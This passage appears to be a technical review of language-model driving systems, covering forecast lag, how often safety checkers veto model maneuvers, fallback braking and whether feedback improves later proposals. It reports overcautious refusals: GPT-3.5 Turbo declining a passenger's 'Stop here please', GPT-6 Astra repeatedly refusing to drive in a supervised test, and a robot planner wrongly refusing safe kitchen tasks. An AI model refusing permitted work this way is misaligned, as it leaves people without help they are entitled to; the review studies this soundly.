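L_sel is the average time the model takes to select a forecast, L_dec is the average time a second model call takes to decide how to act on it, and H is the number of seconds for which the car may reuse the forecast. A negative effective lag means the forecast covers more time than the two calls take. For a model that drives directly, the effective lag is L_dec.

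They varied H with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The last column adds H back to the lag, which gives the time the two calls took.

| Horizon H | Effective lag | Average speed | Time for both calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 73.4 km/h | 4.07 s |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 70.2 km/h | 3.97 s |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 68.7 km/h | 3.99 s |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 67.1 km/h | 4.02 s |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 50.0 km/h | 4.21 s |

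The calls took about four seconds throughout, so the lag fell almost entirely because the formula subtracts a larger H. The experiment also showed that relying on older forecasts slowed the car, a little with H up to 8 seconds and a lot at 12.

Actions can still be late when the lag is zero, because the second call recurs while the forecast is in use. At a horizon of 3 s, the two calls together took 3.40 s, compared with 1.78 s in a version without the second call. The second call therefore probably took about 1.6 s, longer than the one-second step it was meant for. GPT-5.4 mini needed only 0.97 s per decision when it drove directly.

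For slower models, the forecasts made the lag worse. DeepSeek-v4-flash's effective lag rose from 20.31 s when driving directly to 51.16 s at a forecast horizon of 3 s. Its two calls took about 54 s, yet it completed every 20-second run, so the simulator must have waited for it. Effective lag is therefore a calculated figure, and the runs did not test what happens when an answer comes late.

**The study measured a difference in timing but did not show a gain in safety.** Each configuration drove for 20 seconds from each of the same ten starting situations. No model collided when it drove directly or used the full forecast system. The only failures came in the version without the second call, where Qwen3-235B collided in one of ten runs and Llama-3.2-3B completed none. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 26% crash rate would still achieve that about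 5% of the time.

Qiu and Schotten claim no safety advantage over direct driving. They credit the conditions on gap and time to collision with keeping the car safe, because switching off the separate drift check caused no collisions. But they never ran the forecasts without those conditions, and direct driving, which uses no forecasts, also had no collisions.

### Refusals and misheard commands

Like SanDRA, AutoAgent0 requires answers in a fixed format. It also checks that the chosen maneuver was on the list. All 60 replayed requests to its three models returned readable answers. Qiu and Schotten's runtime discards a forecast if any field or condition is invalid, and uses the action with the highest formula score instead. This fallback is sensible, but it means a car could finish without a collision even if its model never produced a valid forecast. The forecast format accepts any non-negative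 threshold, so a minimum gap of 0 m would be valid.

A correctly formatted answer does not help if the model refuses the command or the system mishears it. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested four models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a passenger's speech and has a language model pick a driving script. They spoke 30 commands to each model through a laptop microphone. When the passenger said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. The other three chose to stop.

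In a system like SanDRA, the program would treat this refusal as a missing answer and fall back to braking, which happens to be what the passenger wanted. Garbled speech is harder to detect because the reply can look normal. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech recognizer returned no text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and the model chose a lane change to the left. In the run with GPT-5.2, the recognizer turned an English request about leaving an event into Welsh, and the model still picked the exit script.

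The models agreed with a simple keyword program on 57% to 70% of commands. Feakins and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as a measure of accuracy. The keyword program was a poor standard, since it answered "Please speed up" with a lane change.

Response times also varied widely:

| Model | Average, speech to action | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s |
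| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s |

With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the language model step alone averaged 17.5 s, and one command took 105 s from speech to action. A car's fallback has to cover the longest delay as well as the average one. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models with built-in step-by-step reasoning are entirely unsuitable for cars. Their evidence for this broad claim is two preview models, one of which, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, they abandoned because it was too slow. They are more careful about the failures in general, saying that 30 trials show that such failures exist but not how often they occur.

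### A real car that did not wait

In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let general-purpose AI agents drive a 2022 Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones in an empty parking lot. The agent could request camera images, stop, or set the steering, speed and duration of a movement. The car kept moving while the model generated a response, and it braked when a command ran out.

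GPT-6 Astra often refused to drive during development, while GPT-5.6 Sol drove with the same prompts and tools. Astra sometimes said it was ready and then refused at the start signal. Reassurances about human supervision only made it refuse earlier. The refusals stopped after the researchers redesigned the interface and put less emphasis on the physical car, and every model drove in the final trials. Ramabadran and colleagues contrast this with RoboHarm, a separate test in which Astra refused only 2 of 100 harmful instructions to a robot arm. Refusals that vary so much with wording are not a reliable safeguard, and a car that depends on the model also needs a way to stop without it.

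Each model had up to three attempts. The delay is the median time between the model's previous tool call and its next driving command.

| Model | Delay | Best progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 45% |

Delay contributed to some failures. In Grok's second attempt, the car rolled 7.4 m between the last image the model saw and its final command. Fable's commands usually expired before it chose the next one, so the car stood still for long periods. This was safer than driving on an old image, but it made turning harder, because the steering took a median of 4.0 s to respond from a standstill and 1.9 s when the car was rolling. Speed alone did not decide the result, however. Sol answered nearly as fast as Astra but never got past the first corner, because it misread which side of the cones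 the lane was on.

Lateness can also cause a needless rejection. In an earlier version, the models drew a path and a program checked it before the car followed it. During one test, the car moved 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the program rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer close to where the path began. After each rejection, the model had to generate another full response. The researchers therefore switched to adjusting most infeasible commands to the nearest permitted value.

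In the final version, no program compared the commands with the cones or obstacles. That was the job of a safety driver, who sat behind the wheel with a foot over the brake. The software rejected any command above 3.5 m/s (12.6 km/h) and would have cut out if the car had stayed above 6 m/s for half a second, which never happened. The control software's own fault checks also stayed on. There were no collisions, but all ten failed attempts ended with a person braking. The limit on commands did not strictly limit the car's speed. In its third attempt, Sol commanded 1 m/s and the car reached 2.8 m/s.

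## How often the checkers veto the model

Few papers count vetoes, and the best figures come from SanDRA. On recorded city traffic, its checker vetoed the model's first proposal in about 10% of cases and all three proposals in about 1%. On the simulated highway, the fallback ran on 4% to 8% of time steps, or about 25% when the checker also enforced traffic rules. Most of these figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

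### What the other papers count

Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 made more than 300 decisions in their first study, but not how many of them the motion planner rejected. It rejected at least one, since they describe GPT-4 abandoning a lane change and the fallback taking over. In their second study, the collision rate without the fallback was 23.1%, a rough sign that in at least that share of episodes the car reached a point where no lane passed the safety check.

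The checker in *PlanAgent* sends planner settings back to GPT-4V if they score below 0.75, but the paper does not report how often this happened either. It also does not report how often the third attempt failed and the car used its settings anyway, a number that matters more for safety.

*AutoAgent0* reports several rejection rates, but they are for paths from the conventional driving network. At the normal pass mark of 0.43, the checker rejected the network's path on 1.1% of control steps. This rose to 4.2% at a pass mark of 0.60 and 8.6% at 0.84. The most lenient mark, 0.01, led to more rejections (1.8%) than a mark of 0.40 did (0.7%), although a lenient checker should reject fewer paths in any given situation. In closed loop, the rejection rate depends partly on where earlier decisions have put the car, so the lenient checker may have let the car get into worse situations. The difference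 may also be chance, since the test covered only 34 routes.

The unit of counting also makes a large difference. In a separate test on 12 routes, the program searched for a recovery maneuver 68 times in 12,049 steps, or about once every 177 steps, but it did so on 11 of the 12 routes. Counted by distance, the recovery trigger fired 54.2 times per kilometer when the car could only brake and 20.3 times when it could also drive around obstacles. A car stuck behind an obstacle can set off the trigger repeatedly without covering any distance, which raises the per-kilometer rate.

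*AutoAgent0* does not report how many of the maneuvers proposed by the VLM itself the checker vetoed. The closest figure is the recovery success rate, which was 67.4% with Opus 5 and 71.0% with GPT-6 Astra. This is the share of recovery attempts after which the car drove normally for five seconds. The rate excludes attempts in which the checker approved nothing, so a model could propose many unsafe maneuvers without lowering its score.

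### First proposals on recorded city traffic

Lin and colleagues measured how often proposals passed on the 800 recorded city scenes described earlier. The check was lenient in three ways. The checker used the other vehicles' recorded paths as its predictions, so its predictions were always correct. It normally looked only one second ahead. It also left out the traffic rules, because many human drivers in the recordings had broken them. The checker would probably have vetoed more of the same proposals on a real road.

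| Action in the scene | First proposal passed | At least one of three passed | First proposal matched the human's action pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep speed | 90.8% | 98.8% | 51.8% |
| accelerate | 85.5% | 97.9% | 11.0% |
| decelerate | 92.0% | 99.0% | 25.0% |
| follow lane | 90.5% | 98.8% | 40.4% |
| move left | 83.9% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| move right | 74.3% | 97.1% | 0.0% |

The paper does not make clear whether rows such as "move left" cover the scenes in which the model proposed that action or those in which the human driver took it. The percentages suggest the human driver. Human drivers moved left in 1.0% of the 800 scenes (eight scenes) and right in 0.6% (five scenes). Every percentage in the "move left" row is a whole number of 56ths (47/56 is 83.9%, for example), and every percentage in the "move right" row is a whole number of 35ths. Seven runs over each set of scenes would give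 these denominators.

The paper describes seven set-ups with GPT-4o: three horizons, two commands about driving style, one prompt that included the traffic rules, and one version of the model with extra training. The table may pool all seven, in which case the first proposal passed about 90% of the time overall, and about 89% if the version with extra training is excluded.

The rows therefore show how safe the model's first choice was in scenes where the human took a given action, not how safe each action is. Lin and colleagues explain the high rate for "decelerate" by noting that braking preserves the distance to the car ahead. But in three-quarters of those scenes, the model's first proposal was not the pair the human had carried out. Likewise, the low rates for lane changes do not show that the model proposed dangerous lane changes, because in scenes where the human changed lanes, its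 first proposal matched the human's pair in only one of 91 answers.

The 74.3% for "move right" also rests on very little evidence. Seven runs of the same five scenes produced 35 answers, of which nine were vetoed. A single scene that failed in all seven runs would lower the rate by 20 percentage points.

Of the driving styles used in the prompt, "driving cautiously" produced the largest number of safe proposals. Adding the traffic rules to the prompt made the first proposal only slightly more likely to pass.

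### Why two more proposals help less than expected

In scenes where the human kept a steady speed, the checker vetoed 9.2% of first proposals. If the second and third proposals failed just as often, and independently of the first, all three would fail in

0.092³ ≈ 0.08%

of cases. The actual figure was 1.2%, about 15 times as high. In 800 such scenes, that means about ten in which the model had nothing safe to offer, instead of fewer than one.

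The most likely reason is that failures cluster in hard scenes. When a car is boxed in, most maneuvers fail. The model's proposals also tend to be similar. In the intersection case, the first two proposals both moved the car into the right lane and led to a collision.

The figures do not prove this explanation, however, because the lower-ranked proposals may simply be worse. If the second and third each failed 36% of the time, regardless of the scene, all three would also fail in 1.2% of cases. The table probably also mixes different set-ups. Lin and colleagues report that at least one of three proposals passed in 99.8% of cases on average across the driving styles. If the table includes those runs, most of the cases where all three failed came from other set-ups, perhaps the one with a 0.4-second horizon, which was too short for most lane changes to finish. Publishing the results scene by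 scene would settle the question.

A longer list of proposals helps less than you would expect from the first proposal's pass rate, but it still helps a lot. When the first proposal was vetoed, at least one of the next two passed in 87% of cases.

A high safe@3 can also depend more on the road than on the model. On a single-lane road, SanDRA's menu has only four pairs, so three different proposals cover all but one of them. A program that picked pairs at random might do well there. Lin and colleagues ran the checker on all twelve pairs in random order to time it, but they do not report how many passed. Without that figure, it is hard to judge whether 90% is a good result for GPT-4o.

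### What fine-tuning changed

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B, training them further on recorded highway scenes, each labeled with the action pair that the human driver had carried out. After this, both models' first proposals on the city scenes passed more than 99% of the time. Before fine-tuning, about one in ten of GPT-4o's had been vetoed. The models had not simply memorized the answers, because the training scenes came from highways and the test scenes from a city.

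A model that copies the human driver will nearly always pass this test, though, because the driver presumably got through each recorded scene without a collision, and the checker assumed that all other vehicles would move as they did in the recording. The models may mainly have learned to keep their speed and stay in lane, as the human drivers usually did. A program that always chose to keep its speed and lane would have been a useful comparison.

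The fine-tuned models' safe@3, also above 99%, adds little information. In the training examples, the human's action came first and randomly chosen pairs filled the other two places, so training did not reward a good second choice. The paper does not compare the fine-tuned models with the originals on the simulated highway, so it is unknown whether fewer vetoes on recordings would mean fewer emergency stops in traffic that reacts to the car.

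### How often the fallback ran on the highway

Lin and colleagues report how often the fallback ran in the highway tests, but not how many proposals the checker vetoed. The three values in each cell are for four lanes at density 2, four lanes at density 3, and five lanes at density 3.

| SanDRA variant | Steps on which the fallback ran | Average distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| most-likely, no rules | 6.5%, 6.8%, 7.3% | 114, 94, 99 m |
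| most-likely, with rules | 25.2%, 25.0%, 26.1% | 84, 68, 73 m |
| set-based, no rules | 3.8%, 7.4%, 7.9% | 114, 89, 86 m |
| set-based, with rules | 25.9%, 26.9%, 25.8% | 86, 70, 72 m |

Unless missing answers caused many of these steps, the rates are a lower limit on how often the checker vetoed the first proposal. The true rate could be much higher, because these rates exclude steps on which the checker vetoed the first proposal but passed the third.

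The jump to about 25% overstates how often GPT-4o chose badly, because in most of the test scenarios the ego vehicle started closer to the car ahead than the distance rule allows, so no proposal could pass at first. With the test settings, two cars driving at 20 m/s need about 25 m between them, so an ego vehicle that starts 20 m behind the other car triggers the fallback whatever the model proposes.

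Starting positions also affect the lower figures. In one example without the traffic rules, the car began with a series of fallback steps because it was too close to pass the set-based check. Adding the rules made this series longer.

The paper does not separate these opening steps from later ones, which matters because the runs were so short. Each lasted six seconds, so a fail-safe rate of 25% means 1.5 seconds of emergency braking. If all of that braking came at the start, the same car would have a rate below 4% in a 40-second run, highway-env's default length, provided it did not brake that way again.

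Stricter prediction sometimes led to fewer interventions. In the lightest traffic, without rules, the fallback ran on 3.8% of steps with the stricter set-based prediction and on 6.5% with most-likely prediction. The set-based check's shorter horizon may explain part of the difference. Its early vetoes may also have kept the gaps larger, so later proposals passed more easily.

The car covered much less distance because of the extra braking. The set-based variants give the fairest comparison because they completed all their runs. With them, adding the traffic rules shortened the average trip by 25% in the lightest traffic, from 113.6 to 85.6 m, and by 21% and 16% in the other two settings. Average speed in the lightest traffic fell from about 19 to 14 m/s. With most-likely prediction, trips were 26% to 27% shorter, but the averages without rules leave out the runs that ended in a crash. The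 reduction would be somewhat smaller in a longer run, because the car accelerated more often after emergency braking to make up the lost distance.

### Two systems with very different rates

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) report much higher intervention rates in *From Refusal to Recovery*, where the guardrail is itself a small language model. They trained it to predict whether an action would eventually lead to a collision and to suggest a safer action. In their simulated "backseat driving" test, another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played a human driver steering around obstacles. The guardrail gave advice whenever it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. It did so on 62.1% of steps with an ordinary driver and 72.4% with a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent.

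These rates depend on the driver as well as the guardrail. Without help, the ordinary driver failed in 54.7% of runs and the stubborn one in 67.8%. Pandya and colleagues point out that a good guardrail has to intervene often if the driver is weak. Their interventions were also only advice, so a driver who ignored a warning stayed in danger and might receive another at the next step, whereas SanDRA's fallback brakes at once.

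*Efficient World-Model Planning via Physics-Guided Search Distillation* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, November 2026) tests a planner without a language model, but it has the kind of record that the LLM driving papers lack. It reports how often the planner's path would take the car over the edge of the road. The planner's first choice would have crossed the edge by at least 5 cm in 278 of 12,146 scenarios (2.3%). In 172 of these, one of the planner's other top five paths stayed on the road, and in the other 106, none did.

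After a first failure, 38% of scenarios had no acceptable path among the five. The corresponding figure for SanDRA's three proposals is 13%. The two checks differ too much to compare these figures directly, but in both systems a first failure made it much more likely that the alternatives would fail too.

Zhang and colleagues also publish the reasons for rejection. They trained a small network to repair paths that left the road, and compared training it on examples that required the smallest change to the path with training it on examples that left the most room to the edge of the road.

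| Result for 723 repaired paths | Smallest change | Most room |
|---|---|---|
| accepted | 383 (53.0%) | 507 (70.1%) |
| rejected, too close to the edge | 331 | 206 |
| rejected, direction changed too much | 9 | 10 |

The table shows where the improvement came from, which an acceptance rate alone would not. Zhang and colleagues also explain that the 723 paths come from three training runs on the same 241 cases, so they are not 723 independent tests. They add that the program checks direction first, so a path rejected for its direction may also have been too close to the edge.

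### Old models and missing records

The veto rates for language models' own maneuvers all come from models older than those of late 2026. SanDRA used GPT-4o and Qwen3, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, and *PlanAgent* used GPT-4V in its main tests. *AutoAgent0* used Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra but did not count how often the checker vetoed their maneuvers. Newer models probably propose fewer unsafe maneuvers in ordinary traffic, but they would still trigger the fallback when the car starts too close to the one ahead.

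For veto rates to be comparable, a paper should log the following for every decision:

- whether the answer arrived in time and in a readable format, separately from whether it passed the check;
- the result for each proposal in order, including those the program would normally skip once one has passed;
- every test that a rejected proposal failed, not only the first;
- which of all the available actions would have passed;
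- whether the fallback ran, and how long after the start of the run.

The list of passing actions would be the most useful addition. Readers can learn nothing about the model's judgment from a veto if no action passes, and little from an approval if almost every action passes. A paper could therefore report a separate veto rate for cases in which some actions pass and others fail, next to the rate for random choice. For SanDRA, the extra computation would not be an obstacle in a simulator that waits for it to finish.

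Papers also need to state what they count as a veto. They should distinguish vetoes from adjustments to a maneuver, as in Sun and colleagues' system, and from forecasts that the program accepts but later discards because traffic has changed, as in Qiu and Schotten's system.

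## Whether models improve after a veto

A veto blocks one maneuver, and it can also improve the next proposal if the program passes the result back to the language model. The best evidence for this comes from *AutoAgent0*. The car succeeded on 83.4% of routes when the vision-language model received the checker's feedback before trying again, and on 77.3% when it tried again without that feedback. But the two versions also differed in another way, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain.

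### Four uses of a veto

After a veto, PlanAgent and the system of Wang and colleagues both query the model again before the car acts. SanDRA collects three ranked answers in advance and tries them in order, so the model receives no notice of a veto. Reason–Imagine–Act puts the checker's verdict into the prompt for the next decision.

*DiLu* (2023) describes a slower method. A reflection module sorts past decisions into safe and unsafe, revises the unsafe ones and stores the result in memory. When a similar situation comes up, a program adds the stored case to the prompt as an example.

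| System | What the model receives, in paraphrase | When |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The planner found no safe way to use this lane, so a collision is possible. Choose again. | before the car acts |
| PlanAgent | The last planner settings failed. Reason through the scene again and write new ones. | before the car acts |
| SanDRA | A list of previous action pairs, with nothing about vetoes | at the next decision |
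| Reason–Imagine–Act | The lane change would have led to a side collision, so the car braked gently. | at the next decision |
| DiLu | An earlier scene like this one, with the corrected decision | when a similar scene comes up |

These messages to GPT-4 mark a lane as infeasible without specifying which car is in the way or how much room is missing. They can also be wrong, because the solver sometimes fails on a lane that is free. *PlanAgent* doesn't describe giving the model any reason for a veto, although its score has separate terms for collisions, progress and comfort that the program could easily pass on.

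The example from Sun and colleagues is more informative, but it can't be typical. Their rollouts compare only variants of the maneuver the LLM picked, so a lane change can turn into braking only when a hard rule overrides it. After an ordinary rollout, the algorithm as printed stores the chosen variant, a summary of what the car did and the best score, but not what was wrong with the other variants.

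SanDRA's method is by far the fastest, because the program just checks the next pair on the list instead of waiting for a new answer. But the model can propose the vetoed maneuver again at the next decision, since its prompt contains no warning against it.

### Better choices now and lasting learning

Wang and colleagues call their feedback "in-context safety learning". It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The added text influences the model's answer only while it is in the prompt. In Reason–Imagine–Act, the text covers only recent decisions and is meant partly to stop the car from switching back and forth between lanes.

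DiLu's memory can last longer, but it stores the lesson in a database, not in the model. The lesson helps only if the program retrieves it for the right scene, and if someone deletes the database, the car drives as it did before. One advantage is that an engineer can read the stored cases and remove a bad one. Fine-tuning does change the model's weights, and it cut vetoes in SanDRA's tests on recorded traffic, but those models learned from human drivers, not from vetoes.

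A stored lesson can also be wrong. DiLu has no formal checker to prove that the revised decision would have been safe. In highway tests by Lin and colleagues, DiLu's stored cases did not prevent every crash. They may have prevented some, but the tests cannot show how many because DiLu was not also run with an empty memory.

### One unfinished lane change

Wang and colleagues tested two parts of their lane-change system by removing them one at a time.

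| Version | Collisions | Completed lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| full system | 0% | 100% |
| without the fallback | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| without the reflection module | 0% | 92.3% |

The paper reports 17 episodes, but 23.1%, 76.9% and 92.3% don't correspond to whole numbers of episodes out of 17. With 13 episodes, they would match three collisions (23.1%) and ten completed lane changes (76.9%) without the fallback, and twelve completed lane changes (92.3%) without reflection. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

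The only evidence for reflection is therefore one failure without it, in which the car did not complete a lane change but did not crash. If the full system ran 17 episodes and each reduced version ran 13, a single failure placed at random among the 30 episodes with and without reflection would be in the group without it 43% of the time. The evidence for the fallback is stronger, because all three collisions happened without it. With the same episode counts, chance alone would produce that split about 7% of the time.

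Removing the reflection module takes away both its corrections to GPT-4's decisions and its feedback. The module is also separate from the message about the motion planner's veto, so the experiment does not test whether that message helped GPT-4 choose a better lane.

### What PlanAgent's second and third attempts add

*PlanAgent* reports a larger test of its own check-and-retry step, which it also calls reflection, on a set of unusual nuPlan scenarios called Test14-hard.

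| Version | Score in replayed traffic | Score in reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| with reflection | 72.51 | 76.82 |
| without reflection | 69.84 | 74.08 |
| PDM-Closed, with no language model | 65.07 | 75.18 |

Reflection added about 2.7 points in both kinds of traffic. In reactive traffic, the agent beat PDM-Closed only with reflection. Replacing GPT-4V with LLaVa-13B, an open model, lowered the score by about three points even with reflection. Calling GPT-4V every three seconds instead of every two lowered it by 1.2 points in replayed traffic and 1.6 in reactive traffic. The paper gives one score per version and no spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a 2.7-point difference could be chance.

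Even if the gain is real, it does not show that GPT-4V learned anything from the rejection. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second answer to the same question can differ from the first. If each answer passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n answers passes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 70% chance of passing the checker, allowing three attempts raises the pass rate to 97.3% without feedback. The real gain would be smaller because failures cluster in hard scenes. Still, a checker that filters several answers will improve the result even if the rejections do not affect the model's later answers.

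Reason–Imagine–Act has a similar problem, because the version without the world model lost both the screening and the feedback. Deleting only the verdicts from the prompt, while keeping the rollouts, would have shown what the feedback contributed.

### Trying again without the reason

To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts, *AutoAgent0* compares two versions that each allow Opus 5 up to three calls. In one, every call uses the same input, with no record of earlier proposals or their results. In the other, each new prompt includes the checker's objections.

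All versions used the driving network SparseDriveV2 on the 200 Fail2Drive routes, with results averaged over three repetitions.

| Response when the network's paths all fail | Success | Collisions per route | Recovery success |
|---|---|---|---|
| brake only | 74.0% | 0.050 | – |
| random maneuver | 73.0% | 0.210 | 52.7% |
| VLM picks the maneuver | 77.0% | 0.125 | 61.7% |
| program also searches over versions of it | 77.3% | 0.200 | 62.5% |
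| up to three VLM calls, no feedback | 77.3% | 0.125 | 63.5% |
| up to three VLM calls, with feedback | 83.4% | 0.145 | 67.4% |

The extra calls alone left the success rate at 77.3%. Adding feedback raised it by 6.1 points, or about 12 more successful routes in each repetition of 200. This is evidence that feedback helps beyond giving the model another attempt.

**The version with feedback also removed the rejected type of maneuver from the menu.** If the checker rejected a swerve to the left, the VLM had to pick something else, whether or not it used the explanation. The version without feedback could propose the same swerve three times. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from the shorter menu. Testing two more versions would settle this: one that only removes the rejected maneuver and one that only gives the explanation.

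The version without feedback may also have been a weak comparison. A model that always picks its most probable next word gives the same answer to the same prompt, so extra calls add nothing. Qwen3.5-9B ran this way in the paper's timing tests. The paper does not give this setting for Opus 5, so that model's three answers may have been nearly the same.

Feedback improved route completion, but collisions were slightly more frequent with it (0.145 per route against 0.125). In the random version, a program picked blindly from the available maneuvers, yet more than half of the recoveries succeeded, which shows how much the rest of the system contributes.

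### Which models can use feedback

*AutoAgent0* also ran the full system with three different VLMs.

| Model | Success | Collisions per route | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80.5% | 0.210 | 78.3 |
| Opus 5 | 83.4% | 0.145 | 80.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.4% | 0.125 | 82.6 |

Qwen with feedback finished more routes than Opus without it (80.5% against 77.3%) but had many more collisions. All three models had feedback in this test, and only Opus has a comparable result without it. The table therefore cannot show whether the stronger models made better use of objections or chose better maneuvers to begin with.

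The blocked road described in the first section suggests that models do use the results of failed attempts. Opus first tried to pass the obstacle on the right. When its forward and sideways attempts failed, it reversed to make room and passed on the right. GPT-6 Astra misjudged the motion of the blocking vehicle, but it braked and waited, detected that the road was still blocked, and drove around the vehicle. Qwen also changed maneuvers after failing, but kept misreading the scene.

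These are responses to events on the road as well as to vetoes, and one route is weak evidence. But Opus's recovery shows a risk in withholding failed maneuvers for too long, since passing on the right was the correct choice once the car had more room. A program that removes a maneuver after a veto should restore it when the car's position changes.

### Rejection reports for a household robot

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares bare rejections with detailed ones for simulated household robots. Gemini 2.5 planned 210 kitchen tasks, and a logic program checked each plan against a set of safety rules. In one version, the model received only a message that a rejected plan was invalid. In the full version, it received a report with the step that failed, the rule it broke, the facts that made it dangerous and the objects involved.

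In one example, the model planned to heat soup by putting a metal pot in the microwave. After receiving a report that metal in a running microwave is a fire hazard, the model poured the soup into a glass bowl and heated that instead.

| Result | Bare rejection | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| plans with a hazardous action | 0% | 0% |
| tasks completed | 63.4% | 77.3% |
| safe tasks wrongly refused | 33.0% | 20.2% |

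Both versions avoided every hazardous action, but the explanation made the robot more useful because the model gave up less often on tasks it could do safely.

The full report also includes a suggested correction, which the model may have followed without using the explanation. Wu and colleagues did not test a report without the suggestion, so their result supports detailed feedback as a whole but does not show which part of it works.

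One report may be enough. In another version, the model received a single report after a failure, tried once more, and completed 76.8% of tasks. That would help in driving, where there is rarely time for three attempts. However, the model also received reports when it had wrongly refused safe tasks. A real robot has no answer key to identify those refusals, so this version had an advantage it would lose outside the test.

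The benefit also depended on the model. With the full system, Qwen-72B completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 32.0% when it only reasoned step by step. The much smaller Qwen-7B completed no tasks and refused nearly all the safe ones.

Feedback would probably help less with a simple driving decision than with a kitchen plan. A plan for heating soup has many steps and objects, so "invalid" does not identify the error. On a three-lane road, a veto of the left lane already narrows the choice to two. An explanation should matter more in a system such as PlanAgent, where the model sets several numbers at once and a bare rejection does not show which to change. A kitchen also stays the same while the model generates a new plan, but on the road a second answer may take another five seconds, and the reason for the veto may no longer apply by then.

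### A cleaner test for driving

A simulator such as highway-env makes a proper test fairly easy, because it waits for the model and can return to the same scene. Researchers could save every scene in which the checker vetoed the first proposal, then ask the model again with four different prompts:

- the original prompt, unchanged;
- the original prompt plus the name of the vetoed maneuver;
- the same, plus the true reason for the veto;
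- the same, plus a plausible but false reason taken from another scene.

The menu should be the same in all four cases. If the true reason works no better than the false one, the model is probably reacting to the rejection itself and not to the reason given.

The test should also measure whether the new maneuver is useful. A model can respond to every veto by proposing to brake, which would often pass the check without being a better decision. Its second proposals would then have a high pass rate even though its decisions had not improved. None of the driving papers reports this pass rate for its feedback.

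In SanDRA, GPT-4o wrote its second and third proposals before any veto, and these had an 87% success rate. As a rough baseline, feedback after a veto would have to beat that rate under the same check to justify the extra wait.

Such a test needs more data than most of these studies collected. To reliably detect a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 vetoes per prompt if they used different scenes for each. At SanDRA's veto rate of about 10%, collecting 390 vetoed scenes would take about 3,900 decisions. Using the same scenes for all four prompts would make the comparison more precise.

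Whether a model has learned anything lasting has to be tested separately. DiLu could drive the same new routes with its full memory, with an empty memory, and with a memory that returns unrelated cases. The third condition would show whether DiLu drives better because it retrieves relevant lessons or only because it has examples in the prompt.

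## What the checkers cannot catch

Feedback can only correct decisions that the checker rejects. If a bad decision passes, the model receives no feedback and the car carries out the decision.

A checker can approve a bad decision for several reasons. It may have the wrong information because the sensors missed an object or another driver did something unexpected. Even with correct information, it may test for too few problems and approve a decision that breaks a rule nobody programmed, keeps the car from making progress or ignores the passenger's request. It may also look too short a time ahead and approve each step leading to a collision. Simulators with courteous traffic make these failures look rarer than they would be on a real road.

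### Objects the checker never sees

Lin and colleagues assume that SanDRA's checker receives the positions of all obstacles. If the sensors miss a parked motorcycle, it will be missing from both the model's prompt and the check. The model can then propose driving through it, and the checker will approve. Most of the experiments cannot reveal this failure because the simulator supplies exact positions.

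*AutoAgent0* is an exception, since it relies on cameras and lidar. Its researchers added the parts of the system one at a time to the driving network SparseDriveV2:

| Version | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| with the checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| with corrected detections as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| with recovery maneuvers as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
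| full system with exact positions from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Correcting the detections raised success by 14 points, or about 28 of the 200 routes, and nearly halved the collisions that the checker had let through. Finding a missed animal prevents a collision, and deleting a nonexistent object prevents a needless stop. The program can find such errors by comparing camera detections with lidar readings from the same moment. It flags detected objects that lidar does not support and lidar clusters that match no detection.

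Part of the gain may come from the extra modules for pedestrians and fixed obstacles, but the researchers did not measure the modules' contribution separately. They trained the modules on a few thousand frames from CARLA, the simulator they also used for the test, so detection might improve less on a real road.

Using exact positions raised success by another seven points, but the car still had 0.110 collisions per route, so perfect perception would not eliminate the checkers' other gaps.

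Real camera images are probably harder for a VLM to read than rendered ones. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM to list facts about a scene, such as the color of the traffic light and the distance to the car ahead. It missed 11% of the red lights in 800 rendered scenes and 35% in 800 scenes with real camera images. The two sets show different scenes, so the type of image may not explain the whole difference. Further training on the most common errors improved the traffic-light facts. But at a 35% miss rate, a checker with a perfect red-light rule would still let the car through about one red light in three.

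The usual remedy is to give the checker its own sensors, so it does not share the driving model's blind spots. The checker can also treat doubtful objects as real, but this causes more false alarms. On real images, 16% of the VLM's reports of road users within 20 m were wrong. Deleting doubtful objects is riskier, because if the program deletes a real one, the checker can approve a path that hits it.

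### Drivers and pedestrians who break the prediction

Even with accurate positions for everyone, the checker has to predict where they will go. AutoAgent0's checker predicts that a pedestrian moving slower than 0.3 m/s will stand still, and that anyone faster will continue in the same direction at 1.5 m/s or more.

Suppose a person is standing 1 m from the car's path and the car approaches at 10 m/s. The checker predicts that the person will stay there, so it approves the car's plan. When the car is 10 m away, the person steps out at 1.5 m/s and reaches the car's path in 0.67 seconds. At the checker's braking limit of 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time.

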